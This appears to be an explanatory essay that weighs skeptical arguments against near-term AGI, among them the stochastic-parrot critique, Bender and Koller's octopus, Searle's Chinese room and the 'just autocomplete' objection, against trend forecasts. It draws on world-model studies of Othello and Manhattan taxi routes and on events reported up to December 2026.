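# Skeptical objections to near-term AGI and how to weigh them against trend extrapolation

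## What the objections and the trend claims say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it, and informed people disagree about whether it is a year away, decades away or out of reach of present methods. Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some critics dismiss them as "just autocomplete" or as "stochastic parrots", a 2021 metaphor for a system that stitches language together by probability, without reference to meaning. Others accept that the models are useful but argue that they lack something intelligence requires, such as a working model of the physical world. Forecasters on the other side extrapolate a measured trend, such as the length of the tasks AI systems can finish, to predict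 when AGI will arrive.

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call the two camps "skeptics" and "transformationalists". They argue that the camps disagree about the history and philosophy of technological change more than about the technology itself. Their argument fits the broadest versions of each view, but the narrower objections rest on checkable claims about how language models work.

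### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability might fall on "Paris". A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A chatbot produces all of its text by repeating these steps.

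The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining gives these weights their first useful values. Developers feed the network a very large body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows. They compute a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 if p was 1, about 0.7 if p was 0.5, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns to predict text well, which requires it to pick up grammar, facts, styles and many other things that make one continuation more likely than another.

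Pretraining alone does not produce a chatbot. In a 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2. GPT-2 is a small model, very weak by today's standards, that had only been pretrained. Instead of answering, it continued the sentence as if it came from a history book, and invented a president who resigned under fire. It did so because a fragment like that is often the start of a longer sentence in ordinary text.

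Post-training changes which continuations the model is likely to produce. Developers first train it on examples of instructions with good responses. They then ask people to choose which of two responses they prefer, train a second network to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and the algorithm raises the probability of the token sequences that led to success, whether or not a person has ever written anything like them.

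Piper concludes that today's chatbots are no longer "simply next-token predictors". A reader of the column replied that all LLMs predict next tokens at every stage, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution. The reader is right that the output is still a probability for each possible next token, but after post-training those probabilities no longer estimate what a person would have written next, and in that sense Piper is also right.

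Many systems now in use are agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as a language model plus a "harness", ordinary code around the model. The harness builds the prompt, passes the model's commands to outside tools, returns the results as new text, then repeats the cycle, so the system reasons, acts and observes without a person steering each step. In Piper's example, Claude was modifying a video game when the game crashed. Claude was told only that a screenshot of the error was on the desktop, and it found the file, read the message and repaired the code.

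A test score therefore measures a model together with its harness. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, with a standard harness, and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. An objection that holds for the network alone may therefore not apply to the whole system.

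### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term "AGI" in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing that Mark Gubrud had already used it. At the time, a small group of researchers used it to describe their goal of building machines that could do many things instead of one. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) distinguishes generality from level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Definitions of AGI differ in how much of each they require, so the date of AGI depends on the definition.

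By the most generous definition, AGI is already here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks that nobody trained it for. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, whereas today's models need most of the internet.

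*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of human ability to ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and combines the results into one score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory storage among the worst deficits. But a system that scored 100% in nine equally weighted domains and zero in the tenth would average 90%, although lacking that ability might make it useless for most jobs. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against averaging for this reason and requires high competence in every essential domain.

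A third definition is based on work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave its panel of AI experts and practised forecasters a definition that requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050. So people who agreed on every fact about the models in 2025 could still say that AGI had existed for some years, was a little over half built or was 25 years away, depending on which of the three definitions they used.

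Hanna and Bender (2025) draw a harsher conclusion in *The Myth of AGI*. Emily Bender, a linguist, helped coin the term "stochastic parrot", and Alex Hanna is a co-author of *The AI Con*. They write that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it. They note that OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit.

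Later events support much of the complaint. In October 2025 the two companies revised their contract to require an expert panel to confirm any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, according to *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, they dropped that requirement and tied the revenue share and Microsoft's licence to fixed dates. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society found that neither had specified a definition or a test.

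Although people use the term "AGI" loosely, forecasters can still make meaningful predictions by writing down a criterion, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Some vagueness remains, because the institute's question depends on whether more than half of the panel will agree that a system meets the criterion. But the question is far less vague than an announcement that AGI is here with no stated criterion.

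### Claims about nature, about ability and about the future

Some claims in this dispute concern what a system is: whether it understands, or only imitates understanding. Others concern what it can do now. Forecasts concern what its successors will do by some date. People often slide from one kind to another, and an argument about understanding can then pass for a prediction. Take this one, which a sceptic might have made in 2024:

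- Language models do not understand mathematics.
- Nobody can get a proof of the Riemann hypothesis out of a system that does not understand mathematics.
- So nobody will get such a proof out of a language model by 2030.

The middle line is a bridge premise, a claim that connects something the system lacks to failure at a task. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the models of 2030 will still lack the same thing.

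On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that the Lean community has verified it. The argument's conclusion is therefore false, and so is at least one of its premises, but the proof does not settle which. A sceptic can still deny that Claude understands mathematics and reject the bridging premise instead. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a post the ironic headline *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), and had to add a note for readers who missed the irony.

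In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede make the philosophical objection that a proof should give people insight and that AI proofs do not. They may be right about what mathematicians ought to value, but that does not affect whether the theorem is true. The psychologist Gary Marcus's objection is about ability. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. A sceptic could reasonably forecast that no model will do this without expert guidance by 2030, but that is a different forecast from the one above, and the sceptic would have to make it in advance.

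Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observes that claims about present ability extrapolate from finite sets of test questions. Bender offers an alternative explanation, that the system models which word forms follow which and the testers see "reasoning" in the output. This is a serious worry about a multiple-choice exam, but it has much less force when the output can be judged on its own, as a computer-checked proof can.

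Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who now runs a company that builds alternatives to language models, does state a bridge premise. According to *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, LeCun accepts that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. LeCun argues that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict, so the next breakthrough will come from systems that learn how that world behaves. This claim is about how to make progress, as was LeCun's earlier remark in Fortune (2025) that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs". That remark could be true even if AGI arrived in 2028, as long as developers had added something else by then. It implies a late date only if the missing part will also take a long time to build.

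Trend arguments also depend on bridge premises. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extend the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line. The line reaches, by the end of 2027, an AI researcher so good that a company would sooner dismiss its human researchers than give up its AIs. The inference holds only if progress continues at the same rate and the quantity being extrapolated is what such a researcher needs.

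### How far one observation should move a forecast

Most observations make a forecast somewhat more or less credible rather than refuting it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In the rule's odds form, the odds of one hypothesis against a rival after an observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true.

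Suppose someone gives odds of 3 to 1 (a probability of 75%) that present methods will stall short of AGI. A model then does something that had a 10% chance of happening if those methods will stall and a 40% chance if they will not.

Odds after = 3 × (0.10 / 0.40) = 0.75

Probability after = 0.75 / (1 + 0.75) = 43%

The numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any objection. If a critic says that models lack understanding but that this would make no difference to any test result, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every result. No success can then count against the objection, but the objection also gives no reason to expect AGI later rather than sooner. An objection that predicts failures becomes more probable when they occur, provided the rival view made them less likely.

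How surprising an event is, taken alone, is a poor guide to how far it should shift the odds between the two views. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that a week before the Riemann proof came, forecasters still expected it in 2035. An event with a 1% chance on one view and a 4% chance on the other is unlikely on both, but it still shifts the odds by a factor of four, the same as the event in the example. It would also be a mistake to count every new benchmark result as independent evidence, because a single improvement in training may have produced a dozen of them.

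### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician's guidance, and solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Its results on everyday work are more uneven. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test, but 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on one of automating tasks. Informed people draw very different conclusions. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, while Marcus denies that the Riemann proof is a sign of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median is 2050, more than two decades later. Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar for skill than the institute, AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, and still expect it sooner, so definitions do not explain the gap. Timing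 may explain a little of it, because the institute's panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, and that none of the forecasts looked especially reliable.

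## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Many sceptics trace the weakness of language models to their training data. Text describes the world but does not contain it, so a system that has only ever processed text might learn how words go together without learning what any of them mean. The standard version of this argument is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They wrote it when the best-known language models were BERT and GPT-2, and when researchers and journalists had begun to credit such models with understanding. Their main conclusion is about what a language model is, but only their conclusion about what it would fail to do can help a forecaster.

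### Half of the data is missing

Bender and Koller start from definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a text file. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, and it concerns something outside language: someone who types "Open the window!" has a window in mind. Meaning is then a relation, a set of pairs that match expressions with the intents they can convey:

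M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. The listener gets part of that intent from the conventional meaning of the words, which stays the same from one use to the next, and infers the rest from the situation. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The words only name an emperor, so the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

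The argument then runs as follows:

- Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and those intents concern things outside language.
- A language model, which Bender and Koller define as a system trained only to predict strings of text, receives expressions and never the intents that go with them.
- No learner can work out a relation between two sets of things from examples of only one of them.
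- So a language model cannot learn meaning.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. The definition of meaning is a choice, and Bender and Koller call theirs a working definition. The description of the training data was true of GPT-2 but fits few current products. Van Duijn and colleagues, for instance, use "LLM" for models that also process images and tool commands. Bender and Koller exempted systems that are further trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, where the data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. They also allowed that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs or with records of successful conversations.

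Most of the technical replies dispute the claim that text cannot reveal the intent behind it. What people write depends on what they intend, so a large body of writing may contain many traces of their intents. Bender and Koller accept that models pick up "some reflection of meaning" in this way and that it is very useful in applications, but they deny that it amounts to meaning.

They also appeal to research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after hearing them from a person in the room, but not from a screen. These studies are weak support for the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning. Television shows pictures along with the words, so the children could see the things the words named but had no interaction. And distinguishing two sounds is a matter of form,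 which language models do learn without interaction.

### The octopus and the bear

The best-known part of the paper is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

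O can keep up with small talk, which mostly serves a social purpose and only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks B how it went. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and cannot build the device. But B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, because A reads meaning into the reply. Finally an angry bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. A useful answer requires O to connect words with objects and reason about those objects, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail. They gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

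Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make a claim about performance as well as meaning. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a paper about teaching the debate to students, Guerzhoy (2024) also takes them to mean that more complicated questions would necessarily expose how shallow the octopus's understanding is.

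Bender and Koller need a further premise to conclude that a system without meaning will fail at a task. They supply it in answering the objection that enough text might be sufficient. People always have new things to say, they reply, so O, the octopus in their thought experiment, would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and answers. But a system that lacks understanding in their sense could instead learn general regularities in how people write about sticks, levers and animals, and use them to produce a good answer to a message that nobody had sent before. Whether networks generalize like this is an empirical question, which the definition of meaning cannot settle.

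The bear example has not held up as a test, because anyone can send the same plea to a current chatbot and get practical advice. Bender and Koller say that the amount of text makes no difference to their point, so it doesn't help their case that the chatbot has processed wilderness guides while the octopus had only the islanders' messages. A better defence is that current chatbots have gone through post-training, often on images too, and so fall outside their definition of a language model. That preserves the argument, but it then yields no prediction about the systems whose future is in dispute.

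Scoring the test is also a problem. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) finds that the test shares severe drawbacks with the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. The story illustrates one of them. If a scorer counts O's failures against it but credits its successes to A's generous reading, no success can be evidence that O understands.

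### Code without outputs, photographs without captions

Bender and Koller describe two further, less dramatic thought experiments. In one, developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without giving it a compiler or any inputs or outputs. They then ask it to run a program. In the other, a model learns from English text and a very large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests ridiculous because the training data do not contain what the model would need to pass them.

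They concede that shared Java code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, so the text already holds some of the missing pairs of inputs and outputs. They answer that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Developers now go much further by post-training models on code that has to pass tests. Today's models therefore don't meet the conditions of the thought experiment, and their programming ability doesn't refute it, though it does show that the thought experiment places little limit on what developers can build.

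A recent result comes close to the case of the photographs. Language models represent pieces of text as vectors, or long lists of numbers, and vision models do the same with images. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that vectors from separately trained text and image models line up closely after a linear transformation, roughly a rotation and stretching of one set onto the other. It concludes that the statistics of text can encode "implicit grounding". If so, text contains a good deal of information about which things in the world resemble each other. But researchers ordinarily need some matched pairs of texts and images to fit such a transformation, and those pairs supply the connection that Bender and Koller left out. The result therefore suggests that a modest amount of grounding may help a great deal, but it doesn't show that text needs none.

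### The Chinese room and the dictionary

The philosopher John Searle published a famous predecessor to the octopus thought experiment in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with rulebooks for handling Chinese characters. The person receives questions in Chinese, looks up the characters, follows the rules and returns answers that a Chinese speaker could have written. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, because the person gives all the right answers without understanding any of them.

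Searle stipulates that his room behaves perfectly. If he is right, a machine could do every office job and understand nothing, so his argument is compatible with AGI arriving next year under any definition based on work. Bender and Koller change the set-up in a way that bears on performance. Someone who knew Chinese presumably wrote Searle's rule books, whereas the octopus has to find its own rules in the messages. They say that both the process of building a language model and the finished model have access only to form, and they expect this to affect what the model can do.

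The argument draws on the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. The problem is how the symbols inside a system can be about anything unless someone outside interprets them. Harnad imagined a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. The example makes it plausible that definitions alone cannot attach a word to an object. It doesn't show how well someone who had absorbed the dictionary, and millions of other books, could answer questions written in Chinese.

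### What the parrot passage was for

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) includes this argument in a broader discussion of the harms of ever larger language models. Much of the paper concerns the energy used in training, datasets too big to document, and the over-representation of dominant views in internet text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage about why readers find meaning in machine-written text. People interpret language by imagining what the person who produced it believes and intends, even when no person produced it. According to the passage, a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning".

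The paper then describes the harm that can follow when people take such text at face value. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The passage helps explain why people trust fluent errors, but it does not imply a limit on test scores. Bender and colleagues assume that models can score highly, and ask whether anyone learns about understanding from a model that can "cheat its way through tests".

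One sentence in the passage does make a claim that researchers can check, that a language model's text is not based on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Evidence from inside the networks bears on the claim about the world. Salvaggio (2026), an artist and writer, goes through the passage line by line and sympathizes with it, but finds the claim about readers the hardest to accept because companies use human ratings to tune the text for an imagined reader.

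Many people now use "stochastic parrot" to name the theory that models only recombine surface patterns and will therefore soon stop improving. Bender, a co-author of the 2021 paper, wrote in May 2026 that the phrase is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. Bender also allowed that models trained on both images and text may meet the 2020 definition of understanding in a very thin way. Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", had written in March of that year that people should distinguish language models, which the phrase describes, from whole AI systems.

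Anyone who cites the phrase as a reason to expect AGI late must therefore add their own hypothesis. Mitchell's distinction also matters because forecasts concern whole systems. In Salvaggio's example, a model with access to a railway timetable can confirm whether a train has left. This makes the model more useful, but Salvaggio thinks it changes little about meaning, since the timetable reaches the model as more text. Both judgements may be right, and a forecast of what AI will do depends on the one about usefulness. In another post that year, Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, Salvaggio reported "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when discussing agents.

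Some AI leaders have replied that people are stochastic parrots too. Bender answers, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but they do so "because they're meaningful to us" and with something to communicate. The two sides disagree about what human speech is, and either could accept any forecast about AI.

### Replies about what text can teach

Part of the dispute is about the word "understanding". *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to the assumption that the word names a single thing. Text is obviously enough to learn from if understanding is knowledge of structure, but obviously not enough if it includes acting in the world, because a system then also needs motor skills and has to connect them with words.

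In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued from the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Most people who can use the word "quark" have never identified one and know the word through its links to "proton", "particle" and "physics". If meaning works like this, text could teach a good deal of it. Nobody could then rule out meaning from a model's training data alone, and researchers would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. A defender of Bender and Koller can answer that a set of relations with no link to anything outside it might fit several different worlds equally well. That is a fair objection to the idea that relations are all there is to meaning, but it matters less for a forecast, since a great deal of cognitive work begins and ends in text.

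*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), by William Merrill and colleagues, treats the question mathematically. It studies assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. Suppose a learner can check whether any two expressions are equal. In a language where each expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can go through a fixed list of all expressions and label each one with the first expression equal to it. "2+2" and "8/2" would both get the label "4". The learner then knows which expressions have the same meaning without knowing what any of them stands for. But in many languages an expression's value depends on context, as the value of x does in a program. The team proved that for some classes of these languages the task is uncomputable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case.

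The impossibility result supports Bender and Koller, but it rules out only perfect success across a whole class of languages. A model could fall short of that and still be right nearly all the time about English or Java. The positive result is also limited, because it assumes a source that provides the answer to every question about equality, and real text doesn't provide all of those answers.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue that training itself can connect a model's internal states to the world. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and hold that only one, the link between a state and what it refers to, bears on Harnad's problem. They draw on theories of content in which a state can be about something because a selection process favoured it for tracking that thing. Post-training is such a process when people reward true answers and penalize false ones. Mollo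 and Millière think that pretraining may sometimes achieve the same in limited domains, and that cameras or a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient. But raters reward answers they approve of, including some false ones, so training may favour states that track approval. This is less of a problem when rewards come from running code or checking a proof.

### Tests with invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the popular theory rather than the 2021 passage. They define the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" as the claim that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to follow which, can explain everything a model does. They described invented languages to several models in ordinary English, without sample sentences. The rules called for features that are rare or unknown in real languages, so that familiar patterns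 would often favour the wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen with and without written reasoning, OLMo and Llama, and collected 50 outputs from each for every rule.

One experiment used pairs of letters that seldom occur in English. The team wanted to know whether a model would use such pairs merely because the prompt contained them. The figures for GPT-4o are the clearest:

| What the prompt asked for | Rare pairs as a share of all letter pairs (median) |
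|---|---|
| An ordinary English story | 0% |
| An ordinary English story, with the rare pairs listed in the prompt | 0.2% |
| A story in a new language built from the listed pairs | 57% |

In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When also told that the added verb should be unrelated to the first, all the models chose verbs further from it in meaning.

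The translation tasks were much harder, with 15 or more rules to apply at once. In one of them, -qw marked the past tense in the first invented system and the future tense in the second, so a model that copied the ending would get the tense wrong. All five models did better than random strings on this task. In the last language, the prompt and the correct answer had no characters in common. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen with reasoning occasionally matched an answer key exactly.

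Memorization is unlikely to explain the results. The team searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from its prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The results are good evidence that surface patterns do not explain everything these models do. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction exists under some conditions, and they stress that familiar forms still strongly influence the models. The models tested are well behind the best of December 2026, so their collapse on the hardest language is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

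The experiments bear less directly on Bender and Koller. Their argument most clearly covers Llama, the only base model the team chose, because it had only been pretrained. Llama gave the weakest results, and in the story experiment its attempts at the new language were not reliably different from the stories it wrote when the prompt only listed the letter pairs. But a base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so a poor result does not show that it has not learned meaning.

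Translation also relates one set of forms to another. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learn to translate from separate, unmatched texts in two languages. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. They added that one could instead conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who accepts this can keep the definition of meaning whatever the models achieve, but gives up the prediction that such programs will fall short of that accuracy.

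### Which versions predict a failure

Searle's argument does not imply that AI will fail at any task. Neither does "stochastic parrot" as Bender now explains it, nor the claim, by itself, that models lack meaning in the 2020 paper's sense. A person can accept all three and still expect AGI in 2027, so none of them should change a forecast.

The octopus argument predicts failure only for systems that have learned solely by predicting text. It is also vague about where they will fail, because a critic can always say that a test the model passed was not sensitive enough. Its one concrete example was the bear, which current chatbots handle. The popular parrot theory covers more systems and makes bolder predictions, which have been less accurate. It gave no reason to expect that models would succeed with invented languages, let alone that Alpöge would find a computer-checked proof of the Riemann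 hypothesis with Claude.

All this evidence is still consistent with a narrower prediction. Models should do worst at tasks that require knowledge people seldom write down or that involve handling physical objects, and they should improve when developers add the right images, feedback or practice. This prediction is reasonable, and it would matter a great deal for plumbing or surgery. Like LeCun's objection, it supports a late date for AGI only if developers will be slow to supply what is missing.

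## The argument from next-word prediction

The "just autocomplete" objection starts from how developers train language models. The autocomplete on a phone suggests "you" after "thank" because people often type the two words together, and critics hold that a chatbot does the same on a larger scale. As a valid argument, the objection runs:

- Developers train a language model only to predict the next token.
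- Training on one task gives a system only what it needs to do that task well.
- Predicting the next token needs only surface statistics, meaning facts about which tokens tend to appear together.
- So a language model has only surface statistics.

To support a forecast, the argument needs another premise, usually that surface statistics will fail on work unlike anything in the training data. That premise is reasonable, because correlations collected in one setting are a poor guide to another. The claim that predicting text requires only surface statistics is much weaker. Text contains multiplication sums, chess games and the output of computer programs, and a system that could multiply would predict the digits after "4,817 × 362 =" better than one that only tracked which digits are common.

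The training objective does not determine how a network makes its predictions. Two networks with the same output probabilities get the same penalty, even if one calculates a sum and the other relies on word counts. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, conclude that next-token prediction is a method of acquiring a language and implies nothing about how a system can use that language.

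How much structure a model must learn in order to predict the next word depends on how accurate its predictions have to be. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full. But they also prove that, in any world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that identifies exactly the allowed next tokens after every possible sequence has recovered all the rules. Real language models predict well but not perfectly, so only experiments can show how much structure they have learned.

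### Why the network cannot be a lookup table

The crudest version of the objection is that a language model stores the text it has read and looks up what came next. Simple counting rules this out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A lookup table of the sequences in a model's training data would leave out almost all the sensible text a user could type. Most possible twenty-token sequences are gibberish, but if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible sequences. A training set of ten trillion tokens has about 10¹³ positions where a sequence could start, so it could contain at most one in ten million of them. Twenty tokens is about fifteen words, and people routinely send chatbots much longer messages.

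The network therefore has to compress, which means finding rules that each cover many cases. Those rules could still be shallow. Older autocomplete programs also compressed, by ignoring all but the last few words when they met unfamiliar text. The counting argument rules out a lookup table, but it doesn't show whether a network learns the process behind the text or a very large collection of rules of thumb. To find out, researchers have trained networks on small worlds whose true structure they know.

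### A board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on transcripts of the game. Each token named the square of a move, and the data did not describe the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% before training. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a network only on games that did not begin with it. On ordinary games, including those with the missing opening, that network's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorized games cannot explain the result.

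The team then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. These probes classified each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, they misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with more than 25% when the team applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network.

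A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that legal play could reach, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 that legal play could not reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network was using its internal board to predict moves, even on boards unlike any in its training data.

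Li and colleagues needed a fairly complicated probe, which raised the worry that the probe was computing part of the board state itself. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes later research that found the board in a simple linear form inside the network and changed the network's moves with linear edits. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticizes probing, but repeats the study by other means on seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports what it describes as more direct evidence for an internal board.

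The claim that prediction training yields only surface statistics is therefore false as a general rule, but the result depends heavily on the data. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 transcripts of human championship games, and its top move was illegal 5% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues tested both networks, the one trained on random games played almost perfectly even when they forced it into unexpected moves, while the championship network failed immediately. The human games were far fewer and covered a narrower range of positions, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from quantity and how much from variety.

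### Routes through Manhattan

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues used taxi journeys. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links, and turned journeys between real pick-up and drop-off points into a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-east". They trained networks to predict the next direction, including one trained only on shortest routes. That network found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, and nearly all its turns were legal.

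The network was also very bad at getting back on course. The team sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a possible way to the destination. With no detours, 99% of its routes were valid. That fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. Another network, trained on random walks through the city, did much better. At least 97% of its routes were valid when half of the turns were detours, and 74% were when three quarters were.

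Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. The map for the random-wandering network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They found similar incoherence in ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles when the clues (such as "A is two seats away from C") fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other.

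These findings became standard evidence that language models lack world models, but a recent study suggests a different interpretation. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activations of the random-wandering network and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location. The network also had a "compass" that tracked the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

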